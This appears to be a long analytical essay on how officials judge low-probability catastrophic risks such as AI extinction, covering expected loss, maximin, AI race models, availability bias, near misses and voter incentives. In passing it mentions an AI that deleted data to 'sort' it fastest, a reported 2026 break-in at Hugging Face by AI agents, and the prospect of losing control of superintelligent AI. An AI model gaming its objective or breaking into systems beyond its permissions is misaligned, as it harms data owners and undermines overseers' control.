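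The economist Gernot Wagner, in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*, accepts that a 1% chance is not a certainty but thinks Cheney would have been just as wrong to treat it as zero. One of his examples is the danger that particle colliders could create strangelets, hypothetical particles that might set off a chain reaction and destroy the Earth. Physicists' upper bounds for the probability ranged from 0.002% a year down to one ten-millionth of that. Wagner would spend a little more on studying the danger but would not act as if it were certain. His other example is an asteroid large enough to end civilisation, which arrives perhaps once in 50 to 100 million years. A test of technology to deflect one would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, and he thinks governments should simply pay for it.

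These comparisons are only possible if the loss is finite. Some people would say that no sum of money could make up for human extinction, which amounts to treating the loss as infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. Cheney's rule then agrees with ordinary arithmetic, because a 1% chance and a certainty both justify paying any amount, but so does a chance of one in a trillion. An official who reasoned like this would have to close every particle collider because of Wagner's lowest figure.

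Critics regard this as a flaw in the reasoning, both because the result is expensive and because officials can no longer tell a very good law from a useless one. If extinction is infinitely bad, a law that cuts its probability from 10% to 1% still leaves an infinite expected loss, the same as a law that does nothing.

An old objection to Pascal's Wager also applies to precautions against catastrophe. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because an eternal reward outweighs anything they give up on earth. As the forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* explains, many religions promise such a reward, so the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. Similarly, somebody who wants to ban fossil fuels because climate change might end humanity has to consider that the ban might end humanity too, by causing an economic collapse, a nuclear war and a nuclear winter. In an essay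 on the precautionary principle, Zhao quotes the philosopher Neil Manson's conclusion that a possible catastrophe does not oblige anyone to adopt a remedy unless they know that the remedy "itself does not lead to catastrophic results".

The usual reply is that extinction would be an enormous but finite loss, and that a 1% chance of such a loss can justify a great deal of spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. Those amounts imply that a life is worth about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending worked. In most versions of Jones's full model, spending at least 1% of GDP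 a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. He told Quality Digest that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to slow Covid, which killed around 0.3% of those it infected.

In another economic model, from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a government that cared equally about everyone should be willing to give up even more, at least 10% of consumption a year, to escape a risk of about 1%. The gap between the two results shows how much they depend on their assumptions, but neither calculation treats a 1% risk as a certainty. Many current warnings give higher odds, closer to the one in ten that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares to boarding a plane with a known fault. An official who accepted such odds could support an expensive policy on expected loss alone.

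### When officials have no probability to use

The case for planning on the worst is strongest when officials have no probability they can trust. Economists and philosophers have long debated maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, for decisions under Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities are unknown. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two options. The first will bring either $100 or a bullet, and the second will bring either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Many people might choose the first option if the chance of the bullet were one in ten million, but the second seems wise if they have no idea how likely the bullet is.

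Gardiner took his conditions for using maximin from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had relied on the rule in his theory of justice. The person choosing must have no reliable probabilities, must face some options with outcomes nobody could accept, and must care little about any extra benefit the risky option could bring. Rawls thought the rule worked best when all three conditions held to a high degree, and did not recommend it for general use. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, which keeps people from using maximin against any disaster they can invent.

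Maximin looks absurd if one ignores these conditions. In a later paper on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in benefits or might lose $10 million. An official using maximin would have to ban it, which is silly because the worst case is tolerable and the benefits are large. Many economists also object that only someone with an unlimited dislike of risk would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this because no one can say that a person is giving up excellent odds to avoid a tiny risk without knowing the odds, and under Knightian uncertainty the odds are unknown.

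Other economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that the bets people accept show what probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs know the real ones. He doubts, for example, that anyone has a sound basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the probability that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years.

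Sunstein doesn't think governments should do whatever it takes to rule out an AI disaster, because eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He wants officials to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would give up to avoid it. They can often answer both questions roughly without any probability. Although he has done much to warn governments about overreaction, he considers strong protective measures reasonable where waiting for more information would be imprudent, for AI as for pandemics and climate change. He accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

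In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* he gives reasons besides missing probabilities for extra caution about catastrophes. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophic event is, and politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits come much later. On this view, a bias towards the worst case could be useful if it offset a bias in the other direction.

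The law professor Matthew Tokson applies maximin to AI more confidently in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He was responding to computer scientists who had argued in *AI Snake Oil*, a publication critical of AI hype, that extinction estimates are too uncertain to justify restricting anyone's freedom. Tokson replies that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without precise figures. He argues that when a new technology carries a substantial but uncertain risk of catastrophe, officials should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, which for AI means regulation.

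Tokson also argues that the risk can be estimated. An analyst can estimate how likely it is that somebody builds an AI far more capable than people, that the AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that it then wipes out humanity, and multiply the three probabilities. He thinks experience offers some guidance on each step. Programs already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, found that the quickest method was to delete it all. Other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

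These two arguments are in tension. If the multiplication gives a usable probability, officials can calculate an expected loss and don't need maximin. Otherwise, it is hard to see how Tokson knows that the risk is substantial. His best answer is probably that a rough estimate can be good enough to show that a danger is realistic, as Gardiner requires, but not good enough for calculating an expected loss. That answer still relies on estimates whose reliability is disputed. Tokson says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of such a disaster, so "most" is true only at the top of that range.

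The remaining condition is that precaution sacrifices little, and whether AI meets it depends on the precaution. Tokson's example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models. Such a law would reduce AI's benefits only slightly. A permanent ban on advanced AI might eliminate most of them, and Rawls's conditions support it much less. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the threat, though scientifically uncertain, could in theory call for precautionary regulation under international law, while opponents of regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

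Sunstein thinks pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, and that regulators can usually put a probability within some range. Suppose ministers trust experts only enough to believe that the $10 trillion disaster has a probability between 1% and 10%. The expected loss is then between $100 billion and $1 trillion. A fully effective precaution is worth buying at $50 billion and not worth buying at $2 trillion, whatever the exact probability. At $200 billion it is worth buying only if the probability is above 2%. Ministers need to settle the argument between experts, or fall back on a rule such as maximin, only when the precaution costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion.

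### Two worst cases

Officials disagree about what the worst case is. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most capable people at most mental tasks. President Trump has also described AI as a race with China. People who think this way fear that a rival will build superintelligent AI first and use it to dominate everyone else.

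Cheney's rule leads to contradictory policies on AI. If there is a 1% chance that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, an official should act as if it certainly will, and stop building it. But if there is also a 1% chance that China will use it to take permanent control of the world, the official should treat that as certain too, and build it first. Sunstein made the same objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). His example was a new limit on arsenic in drinking water that would cost over $200 million a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit could kill more than 100 people a year. But some economists estimate that a society loses one life for every $7 million it spends on regulation, because poorer people are less healthy. If they are right, the new limit could itself kill nearly 30 people a year, and a strict precautionary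 principle would forbid both the old limit and the new one.

Maximin requires officials to rank the outcomes, which seems an improvement, but it cannot correct officials who consider foreign domination worse than extinction, because it takes their ranking as given. Most people would presumably consider extinction worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might not. They recalled the cold war slogan "Better dead than Red" and feared that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

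Maximin may not settle the choice even for an official who does rank extinction last. If the country races, the worst outcome is that it builds an AI it can't control and everybody dies. If it holds back alone, a rival may build the uncontrollable AI instead, and everybody still dies. Because the worst outcome is the same either way, the official has to compare the probability of extinction under each policy.

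Several writers have tried to show that the two fears should not carry equal weight. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous. Losing would be intolerable only if superintelligent AI gave its owner a decisive military advantage, which would mean overcoming other countries' nuclear deterrents. But a system that could do that could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and control is hardest to keep when improvement is fast. A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have reason to attack the data centres first.

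This argument works well against people who believe the winner would dominate the world. It works less well against an official who expects only a large economic or military advantage, but that official cannot describe coming second as a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and so has a much weaker worst-case argument for racing.

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when two rival states would choose to pause. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and let the cost of losing control, C, be any number, including one much larger than 1. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version, two equally matched states that both pause each have an even chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5 on average if the loser gets nothing. A state that breaks the pause and is sure to win the race can expect 0.85 − 0.15 × C, which is more than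 0.5 only when C is below about 2.3. A government that sets C at 10 should therefore keep to the pause if its rival does.

The full model adds uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, and allows one state to be ahead. Both states race if losing control of the AI would do little harm, and both pause if it would do very great harm. In between, it can happen that each state would prefer a joint pause but races if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion and call this situation a trust dilemma. They think states could escape it with an agreement that let each check what the other was building. Roussel and colleagues concede that room for a pause currently seems limited.

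This is a better way of deciding than maximin, but it needs the numbers that maximin was supposed to avoid. The 15% comes from expert surveys, so an official who rejects the surveys has no reason to accept the result. With a risk of 1.5%, the threshold for C in the simplified version would be about 32 instead of 2.3.

It also matters whether the race is real. Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and officials have done most to spread the idea that it is. They worry that this idea could push China into racing. However, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan in 2025 to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment, which is some evidence against their view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race so that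 it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes the American government would care about safety and China would not attack to prevent its own defeat.

Some precautions reduce the danger of extinction without making defeat more likely. Rendall and colleagues recommend researching how to control advanced AI and sharing the results between rivals. During the cold war, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. No country would benefit if a rival lost control of a superintelligent AI, so officials who fear China and officials who fear extinction could both support sharing the research, though they would still disagree about a ban.

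## The view that officials discount disasters nobody has lived through

Cheney's rule and Sunstein's theory both concern officials who have a terrible outcome in mind. Other writers think officials seldom consider a disaster that has never happened. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argued this in *Catastrophe* (2004), Yudkowsky applied it to human extinction in 2008, and the law professor Jonathan Wiener generalized it in 2016. All three rely on the availability heuristic. People can't recall an event that has never occurred, so they judge it unlikely, and their governments do too little to prevent it.

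Posner gave a short version of this view in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If a tsunami on that scale kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills 2,500 a year on average. Sirens and lessons for coastal residents would have cost far less than any reasonable estimate of those losses, but governments had not paid for them. Posner blamed this partly on incentives, such as short terms of office, and partly on psychology. People tend to write off low probabilities, and busy officials have a "high threshold of attention" below which they ignore risks. He thought officials should not ignore a disaster just because it had not happened within human memory, "or even ever".

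RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005) summarises a talk that year in which Posner added an "imagination cost", meaning that some hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously" until they see the results. His example was asteroids. NASA was spending $4 million a year, out of a budget of more than $10 billion, on mapping the dangerous ones. Parson's *The Big One* (2007), a review of Posner's book, put the expected toll from asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, almost all of it from the largest and rarest impacts. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), Posner also warned that science fiction lulls people because the catastrophe in the story often fails to happen. Tversky and Kahneman made the opposite guess about films, and both claims are conjecture.

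Parson reports that Posner himself quickly dismissed the hazard of superintelligent machines because they would need decades of scientific advances. Posner may have been right about the timing, but a danger that was two decades away in 2004 is a current problem for ministers in 2026.

Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from floods. People refuse flood insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily. He quotes a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who found people on flood plains to be "very much prisoners of their experience" and inclined to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Dams and levees can add to the danger because they stop the small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that the yearly average rises. If officials think about AI the same way, those who have dealt with deepfakes and fraud may assume that AI can't do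 much worse.

Yudkowsky also points out that extinction could happen in several ways, and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will occur. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%. An official who hears seven scenarios and finds each one far-fetched may wrongly dismiss them all. A warning that covers every route makes "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", as Yudkowsky admits, but it would be more accurate.

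In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) describes three causes of neglect. The first is the "unavailability heuristic", his term for the effect of having no similar disaster to recall. The second is "mass numbing", in which people fail to respond to very large numbers of deaths. The third is underdeterrence, in which the threat of legal punishment means little if the disaster would leave no courts. Societies often learn to manage shared resources such as fisheries after some damaging failures, but they can't learn this way from an event that ends them. Wiener thinks this inability to learn justifies precaution better than uncertainty does. He differs in this from those who defend maximin on the ground that nobody knows the odds.

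Wiener's theory also predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. The reverse happened at Love Canal, where residents were frightened and the health department was sceptical. Sunstein proposed giving specialists more power in order to curb overreaction. If Wiener is right, the same reform would lead to more precaution against extinction.

Neither writer thinks officials should act on every warning. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, observed that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows without limit as one considers lower probabilities. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a seal stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen signs of trouble with the seals, but without hindsight they could have prevented the accident only by dealing with every other warning that looked equally serious. Officials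 therefore have to discount some warnings, and showing that they discount a particular one is not enough to show that they are biased.

### How long a dangerous period can look safe

In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011), Posner considered a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year. He argued that a politician with a five-year horizon would be reluctant to spend much on guarding against it, because the money would have to come from higher taxes or cuts to services that voters use now.

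Such a politician will probably not see the disaster. The chance of getting through one year without it is 0.99. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of getting through 20 years is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For a minister who holds a post for two years, it is 0.99^2, or about 98%. The table gives the chance of seeing no disaster at three levels of risk.

| Period | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 10% a year |
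|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year ministerial post | 99.8% | 98% | 81% |
| Five years | 99.5% | 95% | 59% |
| 20 years | 98% | 82% | 12% |
| 50 years | 95% | 61% | 0.5% |

Even if the annual risk of a disaster were 10%, about four out of five ministers would finish a two-year post without experiencing one.

A period without a disaster is only weak evidence of safety when the annual risk is low. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the annual risk is 1% or 0.1%. The chance of twenty years without a disaster is 82% in the first case and 98% in the second. After twenty such years, the official should put the probability of the higher risk at 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.98), or about 46%, down from 50%. That small change doesn't justify concluding that the danger was exaggerated.

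For AI, the past is an even poorer guide because the risk has changed. Systems that could barely write a paragraph were never going to kill everyone, so their safe record is almost no evidence that much more capable systems will be safe.

Stating the risk over a longer period may help. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, notes that the US Army Corps of Engineers had put the annual chance of a flood like the 2005 New Orleans flood at 0.33%, which sounds negligible but comes to almost 10% over thirty years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, think presenting risks this way could persuade more people to buy flood insurance, but leave open whether the effect would last.

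### Reading the odds and learning them

Psychologists call a choice a decision from experience when it is based on outcomes the person has seen. In a decision from description, the person reads the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Nearly all the classic research on risk used descriptions, and found that people give rare events too much weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found that people gave rare events too little weight when they had to learn the odds for themselves.

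The researchers gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles, for points worth two cents each. Half of the students read the outcomes and odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each click drew a random outcome from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked, without winning or losing anything, before choosing which gamble to play for money. Each student faced three of the study's six choices, so 25 students in each group faced each one.

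| First option | Second option | Chose the first after reading the odds | Chose the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |
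| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

The problem in the last row is the most like a decision about a disaster, because the certain loss of 3 points resembles the cost of a precaution and the gamble resembles going without one. Most of the students who read the odds chose the certain loss, although the gamble's expected loss was only slightly larger, at 3.2 points. Of those who had learned by clicking, 72% took the gamble. The other problems fit the same pattern, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant in all but the second row.

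One reason is that students stopped sampling early. The median was 15 clicks per problem across the two buttons. When one button offered a 10% chance of winning 32, the median student clicked it seven times, and 18 of the 25 never saw the prize. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. This strongly affected their choices. In the problem with the rare loss of 32, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

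Students also seemed to give more weight to what they had seen last. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, and the first half only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to be among the most recent draws, so giving those draws more weight would lead people to underweight the event even after a long search.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that small samples could explain the result without a new psychological mechanism, since students who never saw a loss may have weighed what they knew sensibly. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig, covering more than 70,000 choices, partly supported both views. It confirmed the gap between description and experience, which is one of the more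 secure findings in the field, and found that small samples were its largest cause. Some of the gap remained when sampling error was almost eliminated.

The distinction matters for officials because ignorance and bias have different remedies. A minister who has never seen a disaster needs better information, but one who underweights rare events even after seeing a fair sample would need something more, such as a rule requiring action above a stated level of risk. The experiment also differs greatly from extinction, because its rarest event had a probability of 2.5% and a student who kept clicking would eventually have seen it.

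Elke Weber, one of the four researchers, applied these results to climate change in a 2006 paper on why global warming "does not scare us (yet)". She argued that worry drives people to take precautions, and that recent personal experience strongly affects worry. Rare events therefore cause too little concern most of the time, and too much just after one has happened. Accurate statistics about a distant, abstract danger may produce no worry. Weber suggested making the consequences of warming more concrete, perhaps with simulations of what it would do to places people care about. Sunstein would presumably see a danger in this, since he thinks vivid images make people ignore probability.

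### Why some people pay nothing and others pay too much

Averages can hide disagreement about small risks. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid for insurance against losing $4 of real money, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. In a second experiment, with a 1% chance of losing $40, this split persisted through 50 rounds.

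If half of a cabinet would pay nothing to reduce a risk and the other half would pay ten times the expected loss, the average is five times the expected loss. That looks like overreaction, even though half of the ministers are ignoring the danger. Prospect theory's estimate that people treat a 1% chance of a loss like a 4% chance could likewise be an average that includes people who ignore the risk.

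The usual explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against anything whose probability falls below some threshold. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reported laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones, and gave this as one of two explanations. But in 2009 Susan Laury and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against the less likely loss when the expected loss was the same. There is better evidence for the two groups of bidders than for the idea that most people ignore small risks.

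The same psychology could produce both dismissal and alarm if people take a risk seriously only once its probability passes a threshold, as in Sunstein's account of people who sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe". They treat a probability below the threshold as zero and stop thinking about the outcome. Once the probability passes the threshold, they focus on the outcome, and how likely it is has little further effect.

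*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) describes an experiment with larger sums and much smaller probabilities. Again, many people would pay nothing, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. People's worry predicted what they would pay much better than their probability estimates did. When the experimenters left the probability vague, raising it a thousandfold made almost no difference. This suggests that people who dismiss a risk and people who overpay may differ more in how worried they are than in how likely they think the loss is.

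More people offered to pay something when the probabilities were vague than when they were exact, and those people offered larger amounts. Disagreement among experts about the chance of extinction from AI might therefore push some officials over the threshold when agreement on a tiny probability would not.

A threshold can also be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose that people want to maximise their expected welfare, but that finding out how likely a rare event is takes effort. If the effort is likely to outweigh the benefit, they reasonably don't bother. A ministry that needed a month of staff time to assess each of 200 unlikely hazards would need almost 17 years for all of them. This reasoning resembles Posner's threshold of attention, and it excuses some neglect. It is a weaker excuse for neglecting extinction, because the possible loss is so large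 that even a long search could be worthwhile, and because experts have already offered estimates.

### Lucky escapes

Officials who have never seen a disaster may have seen a near miss, an event that could have been a disaster but wasn't. Over years of research, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have shown that near misses can lead people to discount a risk even more, instead of making up for their lack of experience.

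In the first study in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager whose project succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both very differently from the one whose project failed. In further studies, people who knew about an earlier near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. An official could therefore take more risks after a lucky escape without changing their estimate of the probability of disaster.

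Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) extended the effect from laboratory projects to natural hazards in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that it appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public. This makes the near-miss research more relevant to officials than most of the evidence here, although much of it comes from the same small team.

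In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people take as proof that the system copes, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. If a tree happens to stop a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude either that the house is safe or that it was nearly hit. People who conclude that they are safe are less likely to prepare for the next hazard, but information about the harm that nearly occurred counteracts this.

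Airlines show that organisations can learn from near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) describes a study of data from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen with Dillon and Tinsley. Airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognised category that had caused accidents before. When either condition was absent, they may not have learned from it. No category of AI failure is known to have caused an extinction, so the second condition can't be met for extinction risk. After an incident such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, one official might conclude that people had contained the damage and another that AI agents had escaped control. The near-miss research gives some reason to expect the first conclusion unless somebody explains what could have gone wrong.

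### When more deaths add little concern

People can also neglect the size of a disaster, so that their concern barely grows with the number of lives at stake. Psychologists call this scope neglect. In the best-known example, published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

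Similar results exist for human lives. Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell described a risk from chlorinated drinking water and varied how many people it killed. Raising the death rate 600-fold only quadrupled what people would pay to avoid the risk, from $3.78 to $15.23. If officials thought like this, they would be more concerned about a disaster that killed 8 billion people than one that killed 8 million, but by much less than they should be. An official who also neglected probability would have almost no basis for treating extinction differently from an ordinary emergency.

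Scope neglect is less uniform than the bird study suggests. Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found many in which people offered more for larger benefits. Where they didn't, he attributed much of the failure to poor survey design. People also have reasons to offer less than proportionate amounts, such as a limited budget. Few households could pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds. Governments can spend more than households, but their budgets are limited too.

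More direct evidence about extinction comes from a study published in 2019, in which Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber questioned 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. People wanted to prevent human extinction, but most did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and allowed humanity to recover. More people considered it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. Some people may care about the deaths but not about the loss of future generations, which is a moral view and not a mistake about numbers.

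### Whether a warning should be enough

An extinction warning describes a rare event to people who have not experienced it. In experiments by Hertwig and colleagues, students who read descriptions gave rare events too much weight. This suggests that officials who receive warnings about AI would, if anything, overreact, which is the opposite of what Posner, Yudkowsky and Wiener claim.

The students read exact odds, while the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety contained no probability for officials to overweight. This difference is a weak reply, because people in the 2012 insurance experiment paid more when the odds were vague.

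Officials more plausibly weigh the description of a risk against their own experience. In later experiments, people read the odds and then chose repeatedly, seeing the result each time. Offered a certain loss of 1 or a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tended at first to accept the certain loss, but they came to prefer the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. An official who reads a warning about AI and then uses AI every day without harm is in a similar position, so the warning may have the most influence in the week it arrives.

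Officials will also remember other warnings. Sunstein, who has mainly worried about overreaction, accepts in The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people badly underreact to some dangers. He thinks people may dismiss a worst case because they hate thinking about it, or decide there is nothing to fear because they easily recall exaggerated warnings. But false alarms don't always lead people to dismiss later warnings. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996 but the storm struck North Carolina instead. According to Dillon, they found that this false alarm played only a minor role in decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

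Weber argues that a description has to cause worry before anyone acts on it, and that abstract, delayed dangers cause little. Combined with a threshold, this can explain both why some officials dismiss a warning and why others panic. Unless someone measures officials' worry separately, it can also explain almost anything else they might do. The theory would be weakened if officials' concern rose smoothly with the stated probability, or if incidents and quiet periods did not affect that concern.

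Lack of experience also can't explain why some people take the warnings seriously, since the scientists who signed the 2023 statement have no more experience of human extinction than ministers do. Their work may have made it easier for them to imagine AI getting out of control, while officials struggle to picture it. If so, availability could be raising the experts' estimates as well as lowering the officials', and the gap between the two groups would not show which is wrong.

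## The view that incentives and thin evidence explain more than bias

An official may do little about an extinction warning without making a psychological mistake. The official may believe the warning but have nothing to gain by acting on it, or may have noticed that nobody can justify the probability attached to it. Inaction is much easier to defend in the second case, because an official who ignores a worthless number is doing the job well, whereas one who follows incentives may knowingly leave people in danger.

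### What voters reward

The best-known evidence about incentives comes from American elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of natural disasters and federal spending. They classed payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris as relief, and flood control, firefighter training and earthquake planning as preparedness. They followed each county over time to check whether the president's party did better where the government had spent more.

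When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. Each extra vote took an average of $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness paid off well. Raising spending on it by 1% over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and cut damage in the next cycle by an estimated 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Including later cycles, Healy and Malhotra put the total benefit at about $15 per dollar. Given the margin of error on the 0.105%, the saving in the next cycle could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13 per dollar, and new projects might do less good than past ones if the government had already chosen the most urgent.

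Suppose a president has $27 million to spend. Spending it on disaster relief would win about 1,000 votes, while spending it on preparedness would prevent roughly $400 million of damage but win no votes. A president who knew this and wanted re-election would choose relief, even without neglecting probabilities or forgetting past disasters. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government did spend far more on relief, an average of $3.05 billion a year against $195 million for preparedness. Counties also received about 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point the president's party had won there at the previous election. Preparedness spending showed no such pattern.

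The reason voters behave like this is less clear. Healy and Malhotra found the most support for a simple explanation, that voters reward money paid directly to people. Relief spent on shared benefits, such as clearing debris, won no votes either. Forgetting older spending does not explain the pattern, because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years. Nor does the difficulty of finishing projects in time for a president to take credit, since voters did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one term. Larger projects did no better.

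If that explanation is right, the incentive to prevent extinction is even weaker. A law that requires companies to test their AI systems pays voters nothing directly, and any protection it provides extends to everyone, including people who cannot vote in the country that passed it.

### Whether voters are to blame

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted, whereas Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) asked people directly. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, they surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would put relief first. Most Republicans and most people who distrusted the government also preferred prevention. People favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention, and real ballot measures to fund it passed about as often as other measures.

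The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief arrives after a disaster, when reporters are watching, but a strengthened levee that holds makes no news. Officials may also misread the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials who expect no reward for prevention are wrong.

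Short may be too confident, because people in the survey knew what each governor had spent, and real voters rarely do. But one programme suggests that publicity can help. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave grants of $500,000 or $1 million to 57 communities through Project Impact, which deliberately involved local businesses and community leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better between 1996 and 2000 in counties with these grants than elsewhere, though they could not rule out other causes.

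Even well-informed voters might not solve the problem. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who are fully rational but cannot see politicians' motives. The voters know that their leaders spend too little on prevention, re-elect them anyway, and would punish a leader who spent more. They would have trouble telling whether a large prevention budget came from a politician who wanted to protect people or one who wanted to reward friendly contractors. AI rules could raise similar suspicions, since an established company might welcome expensive safety requirements that its smaller competitors couldn't afford.

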